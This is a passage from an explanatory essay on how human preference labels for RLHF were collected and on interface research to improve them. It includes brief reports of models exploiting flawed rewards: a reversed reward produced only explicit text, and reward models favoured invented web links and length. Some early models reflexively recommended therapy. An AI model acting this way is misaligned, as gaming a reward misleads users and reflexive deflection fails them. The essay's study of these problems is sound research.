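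Labelers read each summary before seeing the Reddit post it was based on and wrote down what it seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. They then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was, and could add an explanation. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could find disagreements and discuss them in a chat room or on a video call.

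Labelers again preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, and the explanations helped to settle whether this was the shortcut suspected in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases of strong preference and found that the labelers' reasons made sense. Thirteen of the human-written summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information not in the article. Some of the 2019 labelers' apparent carelessness may therefore have been sound judgment of poor summaries.

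The project trained reward models in four rounds, on roughly 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 comparisons, each time using all the labels collected so far. To check for "labeler drift", which is similar to concept evolution but occurs across a group, most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of an unchanged baseline model. The share of people who preferred the human-written summaries stayed about constant. This is good evidence against a large overall shift, but the share could also stay constant if a labeler became stricter about omissions and more lenient about wording.

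The new models produced much better summaries and copied less. The paper can't show how much of the improvement came from the new labeling procedure, because the researchers also used larger models and changed the training method.

### Screening labelers for a wider task

InstructGPT had to handle almost any written request, including sensitive ones. Ouyang and colleagues therefore chose their 40 or so contractors with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own, looking for about 75% agreement on each. Candidates also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive text.

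Labelers scored each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. On the last page they ranked all the answers, with ties encouraged. A "Skip" button let them pass over unclear tasks. The reward model learned only from the rankings, with ties excluded. The labelers also wrote example answers, which the language model learned to imitate before any comparisons.

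Ouyang and colleagues changed their labeling criteria during the project. Labelers put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The team also revised confusing instructions and dropped a question about whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because it required too much guessing about how people would use the text.

In a voluntary survey, all 19 respondents said the instructions were clear, and about a third found the work repetitive. The survey included no questions about the interface.

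### Chatting with the model each week

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a looser arrangement at Anthropic. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and on Upwork talked to a model about whatever they liked. At each turn they saw two replies, picked one and marked how strongly they preferred it. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply.

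About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers chose workers mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. They did not screen workers for agreement, and they mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

In the last phase, which lasted about five weeks, Anthropic retrained its models roughly weekly and gave workers the new versions. This phase supplied 22,000 of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons. To separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of more data, Bai and colleagues trained two models on equal numbers of comparisons, one using only the earliest data and the other using a mixture from all three phases. Workers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. However, the mixture also included answers that an early reward model had scored as the best of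 several, so the weekly updates may not fully explain the preference.

### What the agreement rates measure

The four papers report agreement on different tasks. Like kappa in the search experiments, the figures in brackets correct for chance agreement, which is 25% when people pick the best of four texts and 50% when they pick the better of two:

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

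| Pipeline | Two labelers | Researcher and labeler | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful style | 38% (0.17) | 44% (0.25) | 62% (0.49) |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 46% (0.28) | 38% (0.17) | 61% (0.48) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 72% (0.44) | 73–77% (0.46–0.54) | 73% (0.46) |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 73% (0.45) | – | – |
| Bai and colleagues | – | 63% (0.26) | – |

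The 2019 figures come from the paper's detailed breakdown. Its main text gives 38% and 46% as agreement between researchers and labelers, which appears to be a mistake. Stiennon and colleagues left out pairs on which either person was indifferent, which probably raises their agreement figures. Their figures involving researchers, 77% and 73%, cover only summaries from one baseline model.

By this measure, the move to trained labelers and batches coincided with a large improvement, and Anthropic's unscreened workers agreed with researchers about as often as the 2019 freelancers had. But screening may not explain high agreement between labelers, since a separate group that Ouyang and colleagues hired without a screening test agreed with one another 77% of the time.

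In the 2019 summaries, labelers agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, as one would expect if they shared a shortcut. For the cheerful texts, they agreed with the researchers more often than with each other. The samples were small enough that chance could explain both differences, but the comparison is an easy way to look for a shared misreading.

### Five ideas from interactive systems

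This table compares the pipelines with five features of the earlier interactive systems.

| Idea | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing feedback | Present | Partial | Partial | Present |
| View of the model's current behaviour | Partial | Partial | Partial | Present |
| Revision of earlier judgments | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent |
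| Input richer than a choice | Absent | Partial | Present | Partial |
| Labeler control over what is judged | Absent | Absent | Partial | Present |

In the 2019 pipeline, labelers gave feedback throughout training, and the researchers refit the reward model 19 times. Anthropic also kept collecting feedback and updated its models weekly, but only for helpfulness. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between collecting batches of comparisons and retraining. For InstructGPT, labelers mostly compared outputs from models that had not been trained with reinforcement learning.

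Anthropic's workers could talk to a recent model to explore how it behaved. They could not easily tell whether their own choices had changed it, because Anthropic ran several versions at once. OpenAI's labelers saw some answers from recent models, but these were unmarked options in a list, often beside answers from older models. None of the four papers describes an overview like CueFlik's, which showed people what the system had learned.

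Revision is the least developed of the five. Stiennon and colleagues showed workers their disagreements "to help them improve their labels", but this may have meant only future labels, since each reward model trained on everything collected so far. The InstructGPT paper reports no relabeling of earlier comparisons when the instructions changed. In the Anthropic interface, choosing a reply moved the conversation to the next turn.

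Labelers gave plenty of richer input, but the reward models were trained on little of it. They did not learn from the nine-point confidence scale or the InstructGPT scores and flags, and Anthropic used preference strength only to discard the weakest preferences. However, the answers labelers wrote for InstructGPT were used to train the language model directly.

The pipelines differed most in how much control labelers had over their work. In 2019, Scale's system sent labelers their questions. Stiennon and colleagues assigned sets of comparisons to particular people. InstructGPT labelers could skip tasks, and they wrote the prompts for the model's first version. Anthropic's workers chose the topic and direction of the conversation.

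In one training run by Ziegler and colleagues, a coding error reversed the reward, so the model learned to produce whatever labelers rated worst. Labelers had been told to give low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving every labeler a way to stop training, like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line.

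### What the papers cite

The three OpenAI papers cite no human-computer interaction research on interactive machine learning. The 2019 paper does cite several active-learning methods and a tool that learns a user's preferences about summaries of one article at a time. The 2020 paper cites research on ranking search results, including work on learning from users' clicks. The closest comparisons in the Anthropic paper's related-work section are with other language models, such as InstructGPT and Google's LaMDA.

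Shared staff are the clearer link to earlier work. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 paper, co-wrote all three OpenAI papers. Dario Amodei, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, co-wrote the 2019, 2020 and Anthropic papers. They could carry the method from one project to the next without looking for precedents elsewhere.

Ouyang and colleagues called the design of interfaces for feedback "an interesting human-computer interaction problem" and said that more research was needed on how interfaces and instructions affect the data. They cited none of the existing studies of that problem.

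### The argument from scale

There is a good case that these developers were right to leave much of the interactive approach behind. Wekinator retrained in seconds for one musician, whereas the final reinforcement learning run for Stiennon and colleagues' larger model took about 320 GPU-days (the work of 320 specialised processors for a day), so labelers could not wait to see the result of a correction.

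With so many labels, small additions to each one also add up to many hours. Thirty seconds of written explanation for each of Stiennon and colleagues' 65,000 comparisons would take about 540 hours. They preferred to spend labelers' time on new comparisons, and usually collected only one judgment of each.

Labelers were also not supposed to pursue goals of their own. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles labelers can have: extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supplying evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or holding some authority as representatives of the public. Stiennon and colleagues clearly had the first role in mind, since they defined a good summary by their own judgments and hired people because they could not make every comparison themselves. CueFlik users were free to change their minds about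 a concept as they worked, but a labeler who redefined a good summary halfway through would be doing the job badly.

Coyne argues that developers can reasonably treat disagreement as noise in that first role, and Stiennon and colleagues' data suggest that much of it was. If all pairs are equally hard and labelers make mistakes independently, two labelers who agree 72% of the time are each right about 83% of the time. A majority of three would be right about 92% of the time and would agree with an equally reliable researcher on about 78% of pairs. In the data, taking the most common of three answers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the predicted 78%. Removing the less reliable workers did not improve the reward model.

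Anthropic's largest reward model was trained on the pooled choices of many workers, and it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than those workers did.

The argument is strongest for immediate retraining and weaker for the other ideas. A button for correcting an old answer needs no retraining. Explaining a random 5% of comparisons would have taken labelers about 27 hours, instead of 540 for all of them, and the 20 cases about news summaries show how much developers can learn from a few. The argument also moves the end user's role to the developers. If the goal is theirs, they need to watch the model and correct it, which the live system of 2019 made difficult.

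### What averaging cannot remove

Averaging many labels cancels out random mistakes, but not a bias that most workers share. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful", but the workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Suppose 65% of workers would pick an answer with an invented link over an otherwise equal one without it. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the link a bonus of ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62 points. The standard error of this estimate falls from about 0.21 with 100 comparisons to about 0.02 with 10,000, but the bonus does not shrink, so the language model still learns to invent links.

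The reward model can also add a bias of its own. The larger one tested by Stiennon and colleagues had learned to favour length more than people did. Labelers improved summaries with small edits, and when an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the model did so only 63%.

Averaging also doesn't help if the instruction asks for the wrong thing. To find their model's weaknesses, Bai and colleagues had workers provoke it and pick the more harmful of two replies. Each choice made the conversation more harmful, so after the first turn the data contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a dangerous request. Some early models responded to any sign of displeasure by recommending therapy. The workers had followed the instruction, so collecting more comparisons in the same way would have left the same gap. The researchers partly corrected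 this by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask workers for the best reply instead.

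## Earlier findings that returned in language-model research, 2023 to 2026

From 2024 on, researchers tested interfaces that gave labelers more control and richer ways to respond than the early pipelines had. Several of their findings match those of older research on interactive machine learning. Some of these researchers built on earlier interface studies, while others seem to have reached the same conclusions independently.

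### Standards that change during grading

Companies that build products on language models often use a program or a second model to check the output. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool for creating such checks. The developer writes criteria or accepts ones that GPT-4 suggests. While GPT-4 writes several possible checks for each criterion, the developer grades some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match these grades.

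Nine practitioners tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. They started from a task in which a model had to pick out and describe up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. Five of the nine wanted new criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for instance, had failed any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after reading more lists, they wanted to pass those with mostly proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift". People needed to grade outputs to work out the criteria they were grading by.

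Kulesza and colleagues had described much the same process in 2014 and called it concept evolution. Their study is stronger evidence of how much standards shift, because their experts labeled the same pages twice. In the EvalGen study, Shankar and colleagues added that people may adapt their standards to the model. A developer who reads many mediocre answers may start to accept them, and a new model with different faults could change the developer's criteria again. They therefore doubted that more time would have led people to fixed criteria.

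One participant in the EvalGen study twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. Such grades would score well on a measure of consistency, although they no longer showed what the person wanted. EvalGen let people change old grades, but to add a criterion they had to finish the process and start again. Structured labeling, which lets people group unclear cases and decide about them later, might have helped.

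Criteria that people write after reading a model's outputs are not necessarily better than their earlier ones. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), some themes became less common in people's criteria after they had read the outputs, possibly because the examples narrowed their focus. If the first 20 answers are all too long but contain no factual errors, a reader may add a rule about length and forget about accuracy. Showing people a second set of outputs and seeing which criteria they keep would be one way to separate real clarification from this overfitting.

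Shankar and colleagues compared criteria drift to the way teachers revise a marking scheme as they read students' work. They cited Dudley and Kristensson's review of interactive machine learning and a 2014 paper by Simard, Amershi and others on a teaching tool. They did not cite Kulesza's study, which Amershi also co-wrote, so they probably rediscovered its finding.

### Splitting answers into claims

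Labelers who compare two long answers have to remember what each one says and work out where they differ. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested an interface that does part of this work. GPT-4 splits both answers into short claims, and the interface shows less relevant claims in paler text and draws lines between similar ones. Labelers can still open the original answers.

The researchers recruited 160 people online, and each judged five pairs of answers with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. A choice counted as correct if it matched the one recorded in the helpfulness data Anthropic collected for its 2022 paper. People chose correctly 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it. If the displays were equally good, a difference this large would occur about 3% of the time.

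The improvement may be larger than it looks, because the recorded choices contain mistakes. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its workers on 63% of comparisons. If both groups were equally reliable and made mistakes independently, each was right about 75.5% of the time. Correcting for these mistakes gives true accuracies of about 73% without DxHF and 82% with it. These estimates are rough, because the DxHF researchers selected pairs of similar length that needed no specialist knowledge. They also used the same ten pairs for everyone, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much the benefit varies between questions.

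DxHF seemed to help people who were less sure of their answers. The researchers excluded participants who had given the highest confidence rating, and the remaining 138 were 6.4 points more accurate with DxHF. If these figures are simple averages over people, the other 22 did about six points worse with DxHF, though chance could explain a difference in such a small group. Participants rated their confidence after using each display, so the display may have affected who counted as unsure.

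Shi and colleagues also reported a benefit for unreliable labelers in a simulation, but this is weaker evidence. A language model scored the answers, and a formula like Bradley-Terry turned the scores into choices. As described in the paper, the method adds up the scores of all the claims in an answer. If two answers have ten claims each, with average scores of 0.7 and 0.6, adding the scores turns a gap of 0.1 into a gap of 1, which raises the chance of choosing the better answer from about 52% to 73%. Some of the simulated benefit may therefore come from adding the scores.

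The real participants took an average of 18 seconds longer per comparison with DxHF. For the 65,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected, this would add 325 hours. Developers could instead use that time to collect second opinions, but the experiment did not compare DxHF with that option.

Splitting up an answer also makes it harder to judge as a whole. One participant warned that people might read the separate claims and miss the overall impression, and the researchers did not recommend DxHF for judging tone, style or coherence. GPT-4 words the claims and another model determines which ones look important, so their mistakes could influence labelers as a displayed prediction could.

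In *Machine Teaching*, Simard and colleagues had recommended dividing concepts into parts, but Shi and colleagues took the idea from a 1975 study of human judgment. They cited a recent paper on machine teaching, but not CueFlik or the work of Amershi or Kulesza. They said they knew of no research on improving human feedback for language models beyond simple comparisons of two texts. In 2010, Rosenthal and Dey had tested what to show people when asking them for a label, though not for language models.

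### Comparing groups of robot movements

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that gives people an overview of everything a simulated robot has recently done. It arranges up to about 200 clips in a circular chart, with similar movements next to each other. The user selects two groups, watches them side by side, removes any clips that don't belong and says which group is better. Coloured lines mark earlier comparisons, and grey lines mark suggested ones.

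The system bases its suggestions on disagreement among three reward models, as in 2017, but adapts the rule to groups:

score = disagreement between the groups / (size ratio × disagreement within the groups)

The size ratio is the size of the larger group divided by that of the smaller. The rule favours pairs of groups that are similar in size, where the models agree about the clips within each group but disagree about how the two groups compare.

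One decision about two groups of eight clips could produce 64 pairwise preferences. The researchers found that using every pair often led to poor behaviour, so their system records only as many pairs as the larger group has clips, here eight.

Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning trained Hopper, the one-legged robot from the 2017 experiments, for 21 minutes with each interface. They produced 86.7% more preferences with groups than with ordinary pairs, and 10.8% of these were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. The number of correct preferences rose by about 91%. One decision can produce several preferences, so this doesn't mean that people made decisions faster. The resulting robots earned 61% more reward on average, but with ten participants this difference was not statistically significant. Participants rated the group interface as more useful but harder to use.

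Simulations suggest that choosing comparisons well matters more than grouping them. When every method had the same number of preferences, simulated users who chose their own groups trained robots to an average normalised reward of 0.92, compared with 0.58 for ordinary pairs and about zero for groups suggested by the system. The difference between 0.92 and 0.58 could be due to chance. The simulated users also knew the true reward and could spread their comparisons evenly from the worst behaviour to the best. Simon's teachers, who didn't know what would help a learner, seldom chose ideal examples. The ten human participants were told to follow the system's suggestions two-thirds of the time, so their results don't show how well people choose on their own.

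The choice matters because, in the paper's example, a robot may learn to stand still if people only tell it that standing is better than lying down. To learn to walk, it also needs people to compare, for example, crawling forward with lying still.

Kompatscher and colleagues deliberately borrowed from research on data visualisation. They said they were building on studies that Jürgen Bernard's group published from 2018 on, in which people used visual displays to find examples worth labelling. These displays could work better than active learning, particularly at the start, before the model had learned much. Their paper does not cite CueFlik, whose overviews had improved image search in 2009. Kompatscher's group doubted that their chart would work for the much larger range of things a language model can do.

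### Comments, sketches and edits from designers

In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) asked 21 professional designers to judge web pages written by a language model. The designers spent 10.5 minutes on each of four methods: choosing the better of two pages, writing comments, marking problem areas on a picture of the page, and editing the page in design software.

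The researchers turned all four kinds of feedback into pairs of pages, with one page in each pair marked as preferred. For comments and sketches, a language model rewrote the page according to the designer's remarks, and the new version counted as better than the original. For edits, the designer's version counted as better. Six researchers then judged a sample of the pairs without knowing which page was marked as preferred.

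| Kind of feedback | Number collected | Researchers' agreement | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 49.2% | Slightly worse |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% | Little or no improvement |
| Sketches | 181 | 63.6% | Largest improvement |
| Edits | 64 | 76.1% | Improvement |

Ranking was about 17 times as fast as editing, but agreement on the ranked pairs was no better than chance. Part of the difference in agreement between ranked and edited pairs comes from what the pairs contained. The ranked pages came from the same model, and a filter had already removed the weakest ones, so many pairs were probably close in quality. An edited page differs from the original in ways a designer thought were improvements. The agreement figures therefore suggest that editing produces clearer training examples, but they don't show that designers become more reliable when they edit.

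Edits also let designers disagree without contradicting each other. If the total price on a checkout page is hard to find, one designer might put it in a bright colour and another might move it, and both versions can be better than the original. In a ranking, the same designers might have to choose between two pages where the price is hard to find.

The same six researchers compared pages from the trained models, again without knowing which model had made them. The sketches improved all three models tested, and people preferred pages from the best one to those from GPT-5, then a leading OpenAI model. All 181 sketches took less than four hours of designers' time. The reward model also learned from pairs labeled by an existing program, so the improvement did not come from the sketches alone.

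The algorithms available for the 2007 email study could use only a minority of people's suggestions. A language model can now attempt almost any suggestion, but it may still misinterpret a comment such as "improve the information hierarchy". Sketches probably worked better partly because they marked where the problem was.

Wu and colleagues based commenting, sketching and editing on principles that Björn Hartmann and others had published in 2010 with d.note, a tool for revising interface designs. The transfer from human-computer interaction was clearly deliberate, though it came from design research rather than from CueFlik or Kulesza's work. Hartmann also co-wrote the EvalGen paper. In interviews, the designers estimated that they spent about a third of their working time on tasks like editing and 9% on tasks like ranking.

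### Choosing the kind of feedback

Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and drew up nine dimensions for describing feedback. A person comparing two answers judges whole answers they have seen, usually at the system's request, while a correction can concern one part of an answer and describe something the model never produced. The researchers also listed seven qualities of good feedback, which can conflict. Expressive feedback, for example, may take more effort to give.

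One of the dimensions is whether people answer a query or offer feedback unprompted, which affects what developers can infer from the data. Users who choose to click a thumbs-up button may have especially strong opinions, so their clicks may not represent all answers equally. A missing click might mean mild approval or that nobody read the answer. Crayons had a similar problem, because designers painted mainly where they saw mistakes.

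Metz and colleagues relate their recommendations to interactive machine learning. In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) instead follows models from information visualisation and does not discuss the older interactive systems. Shi divides an interface into stages, from selecting outputs to collecting feedback, and uses them to compare six systems. For the 2017 RLHF system, InstructGPT and Anthropic's 2022 system, Shi lists nothing under interactive display, the stage at which people can explore the outputs before judging them. Shi argues that researchers too often treat the interface as an implementation detail.

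A better interface doesn't settle whose standard labelers should apply. Coyne argues that labelers may extend the developer's judgment, give evidence or hold authority, and that each role requires a different way of choosing and checking them. Testing labelers against the developer's answers makes sense if they stand in for the developer, but it would defeat the purpose if they were supposed to represent the public, because it removes people who disagree with the developer.

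Coyne finds such conflicts in the early pipelines. OpenAI chose InstructGPT labelers partly for their agreement with its researchers, but also asked which cultural groups' sensitivities they could recognise. It instructed them to look for answers that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but did not make clear whose idea of harm to use. Labelers may have been answering different questions, which Coyne suggests could partly explain low agreement in this kind of work.

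The proposed solution is to collect different kinds of judgment separately. Developers could decide on a model's tone, people with relevant knowledge could check a medical dose, and a sample of the public could say what is offensive. A representative group could decide whether the model should take sides on a political question. Someone would still have to weigh these judgments against one another. ManiMatrix users did something similar when they set how heavily each error counted, separately from the labels.

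The labelers' role also affects how to read DxHF's accuracy figures, which depend on each pair having a correct answer. That condition holds when labelers judge facts or apply a developer's known preferences, but not when they have the authority to decide what counts as a good answer.

### Judgments that no longer need a labeler

There is a strong argument that these findings matter less than they did. A language model can now compare the answers itself, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Coyne cites early studies in which this matched or beat human feedback on benchmarks and cost much less. In a version called Constitutional AI, developers write principles and a model applies them. For mathematics and some programming, a program can check the answer. Fatigue and shifting standards don't affect a proof checker, so a better labeling interface would add little there.

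Automatic checks work less well when the goal is partly a matter of taste. UICoder, an earlier model for writing app interfaces, learned from feedback from compilers and models that can interpret images. Wu and colleagues report that this improved its code but left many design errors. Code can run correctly and still produce a page where the price is hard to find. In their experiment, a reward model trained without designers' feedback improved the pages, but adding the designers' sketches improved them more.

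Automatic grading also requires someone to choose the criteria. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, a tool that chooses the criteria automatically, on 100 product descriptions, 49 of them bad. SPADE's nine checks caught about half of the bad descriptions, while EvalGen's four caught 73%. Each set wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. The comparison favored EvalGen, because the researchers who graded the descriptions also chose its criteria. It still shows that a model can grade many outputs against criteria that the user doesn't care about.

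Criteria drift is likely to affect written principles too. A developer who writes them before reading the model's answers may not foresee cases where they are unclear. Coyne describes two variations on Constitutional AI that involve more people. In one, a representative group chooses the principles. In the other, a model infers the principles from comparisons that people have already made, so this method still needs human labels.

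It is hard to tell how much human judgment the leading developers still collect. In 2026, Coyne called RLHF the dominant method for training on human preferences, and Shi wrote that current alignment techniques fundamentally depend on human feedback. Both rely mainly on papers published between 2022 and 2025, and neither gives figures for current models. Lambert's account of professional workforces and data contracts is good evidence that developers were still paying for human comparisons in 2025, but it doesn't show how many they buy now.

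Even if the number of judgments is falling, each one may have more influence. In the designer study, a reward model trained partly on 181 sketches scored about 400,000 generated pages, or roughly 2,200 per sketch. If most of the designers had shared a mistaken preference, the reward model could have applied it to all of those pages.
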